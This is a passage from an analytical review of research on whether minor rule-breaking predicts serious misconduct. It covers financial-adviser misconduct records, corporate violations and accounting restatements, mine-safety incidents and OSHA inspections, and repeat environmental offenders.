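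A rough calculation by Egan and colleagues suggests why a firm might keep an offender. An adviser who has just offended is about 10 percentage points more likely than average to offend the next year, and the mean settlement is around $550,000, so dismissing him saves an expected $55,000. But the offenders whom firms keep bring in about $52,000 more revenue a year than those who leave. These amounts are nearly equal, so the firm has little financial reason to prefer either choice, at least if it ignores what its customers lose.

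Offenders who change firms tend to join firms with more offenders. Egan and colleagues compared them with other advisers who left the same firm in the same year. The offenders' new employers had annual misconduct rates 0.53 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average is about 0.6%. These firms were also smaller and less popular, and paid almost $15,000 a year less.

People who choose to change jobs may differ from people who stay, so Egan and colleagues repeated the test on advisers whose firms had closed or merged, all of whom had to find new work. Recent offenders were 16 to 23 percentage points less likely than their former colleagues to find a job in the industry, and those who found one again tended to join firms with more misconduct. Firms with high misconduct rates also dismiss fewer of their own offenders and hire more offenders from other firms. Egan and colleagues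 think such firms survive because many customers don't know that the register exists or can't interpret it. They support this explanation by showing that misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary households than at firms that don't, and in counties with older and less educated residents.

This sorting makes both firms' and advisers' records harder to interpret. A firm with many past offenders may have taught them bad habits, or it may have hired people whom other firms dismissed. Coworkers may also influence one another. An adviser's record is evidence about his likely employer as well as about him, so it is especially important to compare advisers within a single office.

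### Executives with records

Advisers also offend more at firms whose owners or executives have misconduct records, but the size of the difference is uncertain. According to the introduction of the 2016 paper, advisers at such firms are "more than twice as likely" to offend, but the regression in the same paper gives a difference of 0.22 percentage points, or about 40% above the average rate. That regression uses fewer than half of the observations, because it requires data on each firm's following on a social network. In the full sample, the difference is about 0.10 points, or 16%.

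Those regressions control for the firm's misconduct rate in the previous year. If bad executives had been lowering standards for a decade, this control would hide some of their influence, so the true link could be larger. It could also be smaller. Egan and colleagues knew who ran each firm only as of 2015, so an executive who arrived in 2014 with an old offence counts against the firm in 2006. A badly run firm might also attract executives with records, rather than become badly run because of them.

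An executive's record is a fairly weak warning because such records are so common. At least one owner or executive had one in 31% of the firm-years. Still, the link suggests a shared problem within firms. The research on chief executives' private offences found no such pattern.

### Clean advisers leave too

Offenders' moves account for only part of the sorting. Gelman and Shoham used register data from 2004 to 2019 to study what the roughly 90% of advisers with no disciplinary history do when misconduct rises at their firm (*Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2026).

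In the raw data, 17.8% of advisers with clean records leave after a year with misconduct at their firm, against 15.3% after a year without. When a firm's misconduct rate rises by one standard deviation, the probability of leaving increases more for advisers with clean records than for those with a history of misconduct. The difference is about 14.6% of the average leaving rate, or roughly two and a half percentage points. That standard deviation is about 5 points, while the average firm's misconduct rate is 0.8%, so the estimate describes a large rise in misconduct rather than an extra case or two.

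Reputation seems to be a large part of the reason. The effect was about 50% larger when Gelman and Shoham measured misconduct among the firm's advisers in the same county, where clients are more likely to hear about it. It was also larger when the firm kept the offender. Advisers were more willing to leave once their firm had joined an agreement that lets departing advisers take clients with them without being sued. The clean advisers who left moved to firms with less misconduct, and this explained their choice of firm better than any other characteristic did.

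Gelman and Shoham argue that these departures leave tolerant firms with a growing share of offenders. In counties where more clean advisers had left after misconduct, tolerant firms hired more advisers with records. This is the weakest part of the paper, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that clean advisers leave. The paper counts a firm as tolerant if it had at least one case of misconduct anywhere that year. With a misconduct rate near 0.8%, almost any firm with a thousand advisers will count as tolerant, however strict it is.

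A firm's bad record can become more informative over time, because the people most likely to behave well leave while offenders are rehired.

### Records that disappear

Some offences are removed from the register. A broker can ask an arbitrator to "expunge" a customer's complaint on the grounds that it is false or clearly mistaken, or that he wasn't involved. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016. Arbitrators approved 84% of those they decided on the merits.

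Brokers with a removed complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Part of this difference is due to exposure, since brokers who applied for removal had more experience than others (24 years on average, against 15) and were twice as likely to serve ordinary investors. But baseless complaints should predict little about future misconduct, so a ratio this high makes it hard to believe that arbitrators were mostly clearing innocent brokers.

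Studies that rely on the register probably understate repeat offending, because a broker who has cleared his record looks like a first-time offender if he is caught again. The effect is probably small, since successful removals amount to about 8% of the allegations that customers and firms made in the period.

Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether removing a record makes a broker more likely to reoffend. Simply comparing brokers who win removal with those who lose can't answer this, because the two groups differ in other ways. Instead, they used the random step in FINRA's process for choosing arbitrators. For each case, a computer draws a random list of potential arbitrators, and each side strikes out names it dislikes and ranks the rest. By chance, some lists contain more lenient arbitrators than others. A lenient list raises the chance of removal but is otherwise unrelated to the broker,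 so differences in later conduct between brokers with lenient and harsh lists should come from the removal itself.

Among brokers whose cases could have gone either way, those who won removal of an allegation went on to have 0.31 more years with an allegation than those who lost, counting allegations they later had removed. Honigsberg and Jacob suggest that brokers who get away with one offence may become overconfident. They also face lower penalties next time, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily but does not count removed offences. Brokers who won removal were also less likely to leave their firms, which gave them more time to offend, though further checks suggest this was not the main reason for the difference.

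Most evidence in this field is correlational, but this is causal, and it gives some support to the idea that lasting penalties prevent later offences. It has no bearing on whether small offences lead to large ones. Most of the increase came from brokers who won further removals, so some of it may reflect brokers having learned how to clear their records rather than treating their customers worse.

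## Do firms that break minor regulations go on to misreport or reoffend?

The research on financial advisers covers one profession and mostly one kind of offence, mistreating customers. Companies can break many unrelated rules, so their records allow a broader test of whether, for example, product recalls or unpaid overtime predict false accounts. The staff who handle product safety rarely prepare the accounts, so a link between recalls and false accounts would suggest a company-wide cause.

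### From recalls and unpaid overtime to false accounts

Kedia and colleagues turned their yearly industry rankings for products, antitrust, labour and the environment into a score. A company in the worst tenth of its industry in an area got 10 points for it, and a company with no violations got none. They added up the four scores, for a maximum of 40, and averaged the totals over five years. They found violations in 22,885 company-years between 1994 and 2011, about 22% of the total. Their tests use up to 57,920 company-years from 1998 onwards, including those of companies with clean records.

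They then estimated how much more often companies with worse records misreported the following year. The table compares a company with an average record to one whose record is one standard deviation worse.

| Outcome | Chance with an average record | Chance with a worse record | Relative increase | Extra cases per 1,000 company-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 9% | 11 |
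| Restatement correcting an overstatement | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% | 1 |
| SEC enforcement | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% | 1 |
| Shareholder class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11% | 1 |

The paper's introduction gives the 12.5% figure for restatements in general, but the detailed results show that it applies only to the more serious ones. That figure and the 11% for class actions are imprecise because Kedia and colleagues seem to have calculated them from probabilities rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. The true increases could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20%. The 25% figure for SEC enforcement is more precise.

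These increases are small partly because the records being compared differ little. At least half of the scores are zero, so Kedia and colleagues used a logarithmic scale. One standard deviation on that scale takes a company from a score of about 0.5 to about 2.2 out of 40. A company would score 2 if it fell into the worst tenth of its industry in one area in one of the five years. It would be surprising if a fairly minor record like that predicted much.

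Kedia and colleagues divided companies with violations into three groups. The link with misreporting was strongest for the "repeat offenders", which had violations in 81% of years, and weakest for the "sporadic" offenders, which had violations in 10% of years. For the sporadic offenders, the link was statistically significant in only six of eight tests. A company's misreporting was also linked to the violation record of the rest of its industry, and this estimated link was larger than the one with the company's own record.

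The link held after adjusting for the CEO's pay incentives, several measures of corporate governance and any weaknesses the company had reported in its internal controls. It also held in most versions of a test that tracked CEOs who changed companies. SEC enforcement officials told Kedia and colleagues that they relied mainly on whistleblower tips and did not use a database of federal violations. This makes it less likely that the link arose because the SEC looks for accounting fraud at companies other agencies have already caught, rather than because those companies' accounts are worse.

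### Large companies have longer records

A company with 200 factories will usually collect more violations than a company with two, even if it runs each factory more carefully. It also has more complicated accounts and attracts more attention from investors, lawyers and journalists. Size alone could therefore produce both a long record of violations and a restatement of its accounts.

The index that Kedia and colleagues built does little to adjust for company size. It adjusts emissions for sales, but in the other three areas it ranks companies by their raw number of violations or investigations, and it counts a subsidiary's violations against the parent. As a result, companies with violations tended to be larger, older and more profitable than those without, and the largest companies in the worst group included Caterpillar and Pfizer.

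They accounted for size in the later analysis instead, by controlling for the company's market value in all the main tests. As a further check, they paired companies that had a record with clean companies in the same industry and year that looked equally likely to have one, based on size, age, profitability, debt and other traits. In this matched sample of 9,731 company-years, a record still predicted restatements in general and SEC enforcement, but it no longer clearly predicted class actions or the more serious restatements. The smaller sample may partly explain this. Market value is an imperfect measure of how many opportunities a company has to break rules, because two manufacturers with the same market value can have very different numbers of plants and workers.

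*Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) examines the water-pollution records of American companies. Larger companies had more violations than smaller ones, but a smaller share of their pollution reports showed a violation. Whether larger or smaller companies look like the worse offenders therefore depends on whether one counts violations or calculates rates.

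Among the very largest companies, having a record of violations is no use as a warning by itself. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Burns, Lynch and Smith on 50 top companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. These companies averaged 12 violations a year, and every one of them offended again within five years. The data come from Violation Tracker, a public database that leaves out penalties below $5,000, so the count excludes the smallest breaches. If all 50 companies have a record, then a record is equally common among those that will commit fraud and those that won't, and its likelihood ratio is 1. An observer would need to know how often each company offends for its size, or how serious its offences are.

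### Securities-law breaches and restatements

Besides accounting cases, the SEC brings cases over insider trading, foreign bribery, misleading press releases and the sale of unregistered securities. In *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang tested whether companies that break these other rules are also more likely to violate GAAP, the US accounting standard. One advantage of using a single regulator is that the SEC applies the same rules to a carmaker and a drug company.

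Choi and colleagues give the example of Sequenom, which was developing a prenatal test for Down syndrome. In 2008 and early 2009 it announced that the test was close to 100% accurate and would soon be on sale. It then emerged that an officer in its research department had falsified the results, and the share price fell by 76%. Sequenom later restated its accounts for 2009, 2010 and 2011 because of classification errors and a weakness in its financial controls. Choi and colleagues know of no evidence that it had manipulated its accounts to support the false claims about the test, so the two failures seem to have been separate.

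Choi and colleagues paired 77 companies that had broken non-accounting rules with 77 that had not. The companies in each pair came from the same industry and year and had a similar predicted risk of a breach, based on size, profitability, debt, age and other traits. The two groups did not differ significantly in size.

In the three years before the breaches began, 6 of the offending companies and 5 of the matched companies began misstating accounts that they later corrected. In the three years after, the numbers were 10 and 3. If the groups were equally prone to misstatement, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 8% of the time. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, but it seems to rely on the 3% probability of getting exactly that split, which isn't the usual test. None of its comparisons is significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is suggestive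 at best.

The timing is more informative. In the median case, the false accounts began 198 days after the other breach began. The company announced its restatement 601 days before the SEC filed its case over the other breach, so the filing cannot have prompted the restatement. But the SEC may start asking questions long before it files a case, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this scrutiny could have led to some restatements.

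Few of these breaches were minor. The CEO, president or chair was involved in 58% of the full sample, and the median breach lasted almost a year and a half. Choi and colleagues excluded companies whose only offence was filing their financial reports late, on the grounds that late filing often reflects accounting problems, which reduced their sample from 768 companies to 123. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether late filing, the breach most like a late AI safety report, predicts anything.

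### How many companies offend again?

Estimates of repeat offending depend heavily on which companies and offences researchers include. Kluin and colleagues describe a study by Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2025) of alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behaviour and environmental offences at 3,385 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, between 1996 and 2013. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9% offended often. Even the frequent offenders offended less over time. The 50 Fortune 500 companies all reoffended, which is less surprising given that they were much larger and that Violation Tracker covers many more types of offence.

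The figure for British environmental cases falls between these two. According to the review, Hunter (2023) found 4,866 violations by 2,952 companies between 2000 and 2016, with 528 companies responsible for 2,442 of them. The other 2,424 companies had the remaining 2,424 violations, or one each, so about 18% of the offenders had more than one violation in those 17 years. These repeat offenders averaged between four and five violations. Companies that were relatively new at the time of their first offence were more likely to reoffend.

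Across the review, a small number of companies commit a large share of the recorded offences, and several studies find that earlier offences predict later ones. But most of the 33 studies cover only one or two types of offence, and only one of the broader studies analysed each type separately. A handful distinguish trivial offences from serious ones, mainly to see whether they have the same causes. The studies are therefore good evidence that some companies keep offending, but they rarely test whether a company with only minor offences goes on to commit a serious one.

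The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare different companies or follow the same ones over time. In Simpson and Schell's (2009) study of workplace-safety violations, companies with more past violations than others also had more later ones. But individual companies tended to have fewer violations in the years after being caught. Both findings can be true if some companies are consistently worse than others but each improves somewhat after a bad year. The improvement might be a response to enforcement, or the bad year might have been partly bad luck.

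Prosecutions are a more serious measure of reoffending, but the US government does not publish a corporate crime rate. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) instead used banks' reports of suspicious transactions involving their own insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and whistleblowers' tips to the SEC. All three rose during the 2010s. Each could have risen without an increase in crime, for instance because more people had heard about the large rewards for whistleblowers. Lund and Sarin point out that complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016 while other complaints kept rising, which is hard to explain if consumers were simply becoming more familiar with the complaints system.

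They also found a steep rise between 2001 and 2018 in the number of public companies that federal prosecutors had pursued more than once. Some of this rise may come from the definition, because no company could be a repeat offender at the start of 2001, and by 2018 prosecutors had had 18 years to catch each company a second time. But a general increase in prosecutions does not explain the rise, since the Justice Department filed 29% fewer corporate prosecutions in 2014 than in 2004.

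### Did punishment change the pattern?

Lund and Sarin suspect that fines are too small to deter large companies. Repeat offenders paid fines about twice as large as other offenders did, but the repeat offenders were so much bigger that their fines were tiny relative to their assets or number of employees. This is consistent with weak deterrence but doesn't establish it, because a company with more employees has more people who might commit a crime. Large companies would therefore probably reoffend more often even if their fines grew in proportion to their size.

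The same problem affects any comparison between types of punishment. Prosecutors increasingly settle with companies without requiring a guilty plea. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them later if the company meets conditions, and in a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges. The number of these agreements reached 101 in 2015, roughly ten times the number in 2005, and the use of settlements grew especially among the largest companies. If companies with agreements reoffend more often than companies that plead guilty, the agreements might be too lenient, or they might go to larger companies. A fair test would have to compare companies of similar size that had committed similar crimes, and allow for prosecutors offering agreements to companies they consider more likely to reform.

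The wider evidence on deterrence is mixed. Kluin and colleagues cite three studies in which tougher laws or criminal penalties were followed by less offending. One, by Harte (2011), found that illegal behaviour declined after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened rules on corporate accounting and governance. Two others, including Hunter's British study, found that sanctions made little difference to environmental offending.

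The other was the water-pollution study by Simpson and colleagues, which has unusually good data. American factories with a permit to discharge waste into rivers and lakes must measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so the number of recorded violations depends less on where inspectors choose to go than in most enforcement data, although a factory could still report false figures. Simpson and colleagues added up each parent company's violations by quarter and examined what happened after regulators imposed sanctions, which ranged from phone calls and warning letters to formal orders.

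Companies that received sanctions had more violations in the next quarter, but regulators concentrate on the worst polluters, which would probably have had more violations anyway. Once Simpson and colleagues controlled for earlier violations and other company traits, and allowed two quarters for sanctions to work, most of the association disappeared. Formal sanctions were still linked to slightly more violations for some pollutants when the researchers included court cases. They attribute this to regulators taking the worst offenders to court, because a sanction could increase violations only if the company deliberately neglected its pollution controls. Violations did not clearly fall after a sanction in any of the main comparisons.

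Past violations predicted a company's later violations much better than sanctions did. In the same models, each additional violation in one quarter was associated with about 0.65 more in the next. Part of this association probably comes from the same faulty equipment continuing to leak, since Simpson and colleagues think companies often need more than three months to fix a problem. It is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting disregard for rules than the adviser data, in which the extra risk was still visible nine years later.

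Simpson and colleagues also asked company managers how they would act in hypothetical situations. Legal sanctions substantially affected the managers' stated decisions, as did their own ethical views and their company's internal compliance system. The survey results may differ from the pollution records because managers overstate how much they would respond to sanctions. Real sanctions may also have been too rare to matter, since the companies received an average of one every two quarters and none in most quarters.

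## Do environmental and workplace-safety records predict serious harm?

Most of the company studies use one official finding, such as a fine, to predict another, such as an SEC enforcement release. With workplace-safety records, researchers can test whether a company's record predicts deaths, which are recorded whether or not a regulator already suspected the company.

Inspectors' records of rule violations, such as an unguarded machine, might give warning of a death. So might records of minor accidents and near misses (events that could have hurt someone but didn't). Only the violations are clearly misconduct, since an accident may come from a lapse or bad luck.

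The two records also point to different companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates most American workplaces. When it chooses sites to inspect by injury rate alone, it visits many that fully comply with the rules, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. It also misses sites where conditions are dangerous but nobody has yet been badly hurt, or where the company under-reports injuries.

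### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents for a book published in 1931. For every major injury he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody, and he drew the numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing the small incidents at the base.

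The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion, because small incidents would outnumber deaths even if the two had unrelated causes. An office might have 300 paper cuts for every employee killed in a car crash on a work trip, but preventing the paper cuts would not prevent the crashes. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are not available.

In American mining, the leading causes of death differ from those of injuries and near misses. Handling materials caused 34% of the injuries that made miners miss work between 2000 and 2012, but it was not among the ten leading causes of death (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, *Heinrich Revisited*, 2020). Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but less than 1% of near misses. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. Efforts to prevent the most common small incidents would therefore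 miss much of what kills miners.

### Minor incidents and deaths at the same mine

Minor accidents could still predict deaths even when their causes differ, because a badly run mine might have more accidents of every kind. Yorio and Moore (2018) tested this in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, using data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They estimated how the number of incidents of each severity at a mine in one year related to the chance of at least one death there the next year.

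Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years, or about one in 300. (The paper says 86.3% of mine-years had no death, which can't be right for a sample this large.) Only 574 mines had any deaths, and 69 of those had deaths in more than one year.

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death the following year by 1.10. Because deaths are so rare, the probability is multiplied by almost the same amount.

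| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other incident types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days or restricted the miner's duties | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed medical treatment but cost no days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

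The large figures in the middle column mostly reflect the size of the mine. In the year before a death, mines averaged 5.5 injuries that caused missed workdays, about ten times as many as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. A regulator can use the unadjusted figures to predict where the next death is likely, but the adjusted ones are a better guide to whether a mine is unusually dangerous for its size.

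After the adjustment, minor incidents predict deaths only weakly. Ten additional near misses would raise the odds of a death by about 22%, from one death every 300 years at an average mine to one about every 245. Yorio and Moore calculate from the unadjusted figures that 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, but odds ratios multiply, so the correct number is about 25.

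Even the small effect of near misses may be partly due to the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines produce sand and gravel, mostly from open pits, and the analysis does not separate them from underground mines. A mine that reports a roof fall is almost certainly underground, where deaths are more common anyway. Near misses in these data are also more serious than the name suggests. Mines must report only certain events, such as unplanned roof falls, explosions and hoist failures, and many of these could easily have killed someone, even though they caused little harm.

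### Why the triangle depends on the categories

Yorio and Moore tested whether the predictive effects follow Heinrich's triangle. If his idea holds at the level of a single mine, the effect of one more incident should shrink steadily from disabling injuries down to near misses. The effects did not follow this pattern when incidents were grouped by the regulator's categories. Injuries that needed only treatment had a larger effect than injuries that caused lost workdays, and neither had a clear effect after the adjustment.

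One likely reason is that the regulator puts a one-day absence for a sprain in the same category as a six-month absence for a crushed leg. Yorio and Moore therefore grouped mines by the total number of days that injured miners lost or spent on restricted duties in a year. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times as high at those that lost 17 to 100, and 17.34 times as high at those that lost more than 100. Adjusting for hours worked reduced these ratios to 0.95 (no significant difference), 1.75 and 2.69. The odds of a death were still higher at mines that lost more than 16 days, and highest at those that lost more than 100, which is consistent with a triangle.

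There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, total days lost reflects both the number of injuries and their severity, so twenty injuries of six days each would put a mine above 100 days. When Yorio and Moore used the average number of days lost per incident instead, only mines with an average above ten days had clearly higher odds after the adjustment (1.64). Second, they chose the boundaries between groups after trying several and seeing where the effect changed, which tends to make a pattern look neater than it would in new data.

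Under both groupings, serious injuries and large amounts of lost time at a mine were warning signs, but small amounts of lost time predicted nothing once the size of the mine was taken into account.

### Two more mining studies

Coal-mine data from 1996 to 2006 support the same conclusion. In *Enhancing severe injury surveillance*, Poplin, Miller and colleagues (2013) scored injuries on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), and adjusted for the number of employees and whether the mine was underground. Mines with one injury scored 3 or higher had twice the odds of a death the next year as mines with none (odds ratio 2.02). When the researchers counted all injuries, or all those scored 2 or higher, they found no significant link.

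The association is stronger in the raw counts. A death occurred in 13 of the 153 mine-years that followed a year with a serious injury (8.5%), compared with 182 of the other 15,855 (1.1%). That is a relative risk of about 7, but most of the increase disappears after adjusting for size and mine type. Serious injuries also miss most fatal years as a warning sign, since 182 of the 195 fatal years followed a year without one.

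Some of these serious injuries were presumably deaths, since 42 of the 206 injuries scored 3 or higher were in the untreatable category. The study may therefore partly show that earlier deaths predict later ones, which has little to do with minor incidents.

Poplin and colleagues also read the accident reports for the 13 pairs of a serious injury and a later death. The circumstances were similar in five of the 12 underground pairs, such as rock falling from the roof, and in the one surface pair, where supports failed during repair work. About half of the pairs therefore had no obvious shared cause. Some of the similar pairs may be coincidences, because falling rock is so common in underground mines.

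A later study of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), found a slightly different pattern. It adjusted for hours worked and tested each type of incident separately. Each additional injury that caused lost workdays raised the odds of a death the next year by 2%, each injury that needed only treatment by 4%, and each near miss by 3%. Permanently disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, had no significant effect. This disagreement suggests that the estimates for individual categories are unstable. Near misses are the only category with a significant effect in both studies, but the studies share seven years of data, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Like the earlier study, this one does not adjust for mine type.

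### When few incidents are a bad sign

Yorio and colleagues also found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death, while the number of injuries did not clearly change. They think a death makes miners and managers more willing to report. If so, the number of reported near misses partly measures how attentive and honest people at a mine are, and a low number can mean they are hiding problems.

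That may be why studies in some other settings give the opposite result. Yorio and colleagues describe research in which construction companies that pushed their injury numbers close to zero were more likely to have deaths. They also describe research in commercial aviation that linked more reported incidents to fewer deaths. In another study, American states with low rates of non-fatal injury tended to have high rates of fatal injury. One explanation is that pressure to show a clean record discourages workers from reporting small problems that managers could fix.

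Minor injuries can also come from different hazards than catastrophes do. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of a catastrophe. A refinery can have few slips and falls while the equipment that holds back flammable liquid is failing. Yorio and colleagues also cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that small incidents help explain the causes of large ones only when both involve the same type of hazard. The research on financial offences suggests something similar, since repeat offenders tend to commit the same kind of offence again.

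### Do violations predict injuries?

Mines are a good place to study violations because the law requires federal inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, so a mine's record depends less than most safety records on whether a regulator chose to inspect. In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) used more than 900,000 citations (official notices of a violation) from 2003 to 2010 to predict the number of injuries and illnesses at each mine the following year. They adjusted for the number of employees, their average hours, and the mine's injuries in the previous year.

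If violations are a warning sign, mines with more citations should go on to have more injuries. They had slightly fewer:

| One additional citation for | Injuries the next year, 2003–2005 data | Injuries the next year, 2006–2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1.5% fewer | 0.2% fewer |
| A violation involving high negligence or reckless disregard | 1.0% fewer | 0.3% fewer |
| A missing or inadequate safety plan | 4.5% fewer | 4.8% fewer |
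| Failure to check for hazards | 4.4% fewer | 5.8% fewer |
| Failure to investigate or correct the causes of an incident | 18.5% fewer | 10.1% fewer |

Breaking safety rules may still be harmful despite this result, because a citation both reveals a danger and forces the mine to deal with it. Suppose mines with blocked escape routes would otherwise have 10% more injuries than similar mines. If a citation makes managers clear the route and look for other problems, and injuries fall by 11% as a result, the cited mines will have about 2% fewer injuries than the others, and a researcher would see only that 2% difference. The adjustment for earlier injuries hides more of the danger, because a mine that has been dangerous for years will already have a high injury count.

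Yorio and colleagues interpret the figures as effects of enforcement. They suggest that citations about planning and checking work better than citations for a particular hazard because managers learn from them how to prevent accidents. That is plausible, but inspectors did not issue citations at random, so mines that received different kinds may have differed in other ways. The largest figures are the least reliable because they concern only two rules, and the average mine received a citation under either of them about once in 50 years.

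The small figure for negligence is the most relevant to whether carelessness about rules predicts harm. Inspectors use negligence labels when, for example, a mine has broken the same rule before or its managers knew about the violation. Mines with these labels did not have noticeably more injuries than other mines with the same history, as they should have if they had stayed as careless as before. The study can't show whether their managers became more careful or the label was a poor measure of carelessness.

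A mine may also have a long list of violations because somebody died there. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) used data from 2000 to 2014 to compare the same underground coal mines before and after a death. Recorded violations and penalties increased in the first year after a death, and inspections were 23% above average in the second year.

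Less severe accidents fell by 14% after a death, but severe ones did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that the two fall together, though severe accidents are rare enough that a moderate fall would be hard to detect. In the second year after a disaster (an accident that killed at least five people) at another mine in the same state, less severe accidents were down 17% and deaths were down 83%, with no increase in inspections. The mines may have become more cautious in general, in which case the fall in less severe accidents did not cause the fall in deaths.

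### What random inspections show

OSHA normally concentrates its inspections on high-risk workplaces, as Singleton and Li (2017) note in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, so a simple comparison makes inspected workplaces look less safe than uninspected ones. To separate what an inspection reveals about a workplace's safety from the inspection's effect on it, researchers need inspections that don't depend on how dangerous the workplace is.

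Each year from 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. Many local offices did not have enough staff to inspect every workplace on their list, so a computer chose some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the chosen workplaces with the rest. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. A serious injury here means one that kept a worker away from work, so most were far less severe than a death.

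The essay *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that an earlier study of random inspections in California found almost the same reduction in injury rates, 9.4%. This is much stronger evidence that enforcement prevents harm than the mining correlations are. It only partly supports the claim that punishing minor breaches prevents serious ones, because inspectors do more than issue fines. They also walk through the whole site, explain that it has a high injury rate, and discuss the strengths and weaknesses of its safety programme, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

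Johnson and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries. Most of its inputs were measures of past injuries, such as the average number of serious injuries over the previous four years. It also used each workplace's size, industry and location. Among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, the predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in later injuries. Some of that reflects differences in size, since a large warehouse will have more injuries than a small one nearly every year.

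According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, the model's only variables about a workplace's own compliance were whether OSHA had ever inspected it and whether a complaint had led to an inspection in the previous three years. The study therefore shows that past injuries predict later injuries, but does not test whether past violations predict them.

A long injury record is more useful than a short one for choosing which workplaces to inspect. OSHA had been choosing them by their injury rate in a single year, two years earlier. If it had used their injuries over the previous four years instead, it would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries with the same number of inspections, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Using the model's predictions would have raised this only to 2.1 times. Part of the gain may come from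 inspecting larger workplaces, because the better rules seem to rank workplaces by the number of injuries rather than the rate. One year's rate is also noisy, since a workplace that has one bad episode every twenty years will look terrible in that year, even if managers fix the problem immediately.

### Which polluters offend again?

Environmental studies examine actual violations, but they mostly measure repeat offending rather than the harm that follows. In English cases from 2000 to 2016, large companies, utilities and new companies were more likely to reoffend (Hunter, 2023, *Pinpointing persistent polluters*). A fine for the first offence did not predict whether a company would reoffend, though the fines may have gone to worse offenders.

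The result for utilities is hard to interpret. Water companies have many chances to pollute because they run many sites that discharge into rivers, and they are also closely watched. The regulator inspected water companies more than 10,000 times in a single year, according to the Environment Agency's *Media coverage on enforcement undertakings* (2026). Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, cautions that nobody knows the total number of environmental offences, so nobody can say whether utilities receive more than their share of enforcement. Still, The Independent reported in the early 2000s that Anglian Water, Welsh Water and Thames Water had appeared on the agency's list of poor performers every year.

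Money trouble may explain part of the pattern. In *Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation*, Hunter (2025) compared 445 companies that had violated environmental rules once between 2010 and 2021, 1,826 that had done so repeatedly, and 4,500 with no recorded violations. Companies with larger short-term debts, lower income, fewer assets and a lower return on the capital they used were more likely to be violators. Violators also tended to have a higher return on equity, but this can reflect heavy debt rather than financial health, because a company with little equity can show a high return on even a modest profit.

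A company that is short of cash might put off repairing a leaking tank and also neglect other requirements. Its past violations would then predict later ones while the money trouble lasted, even if its managers had no particular contempt for rules. But the financial signs were similar for one-time and repeat violators, so they are better for telling violators from compliant companies than for identifying which violators will offend again. Being a utility was the only characteristic linked specifically to repeat violations.

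About 80% of the violators in this study were repeat violators, compared with 18% in the earlier English data. The difference probably comes from which companies and breaches each study counted, since companies are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few years.

None of these studies, including the one of American water-pollution records, tests whether companies with only small breaches later cause serious spills. A better test would compare companies whose only violations were late reports or discharges slightly over the limit with similar companies that had clean records, and count how many in each group later had a major discharge.

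## Does small misconduct grow into large misconduct?

A small overstatement of profit can create the need for a larger one later, whereas leaving a tank leaking doesn't force a manager to leave a bigger one leaking the next year. If such escalation in false accounts is common, it supports Mary Jo White's case for pursuing minor violations.

### How a small overstatement grows

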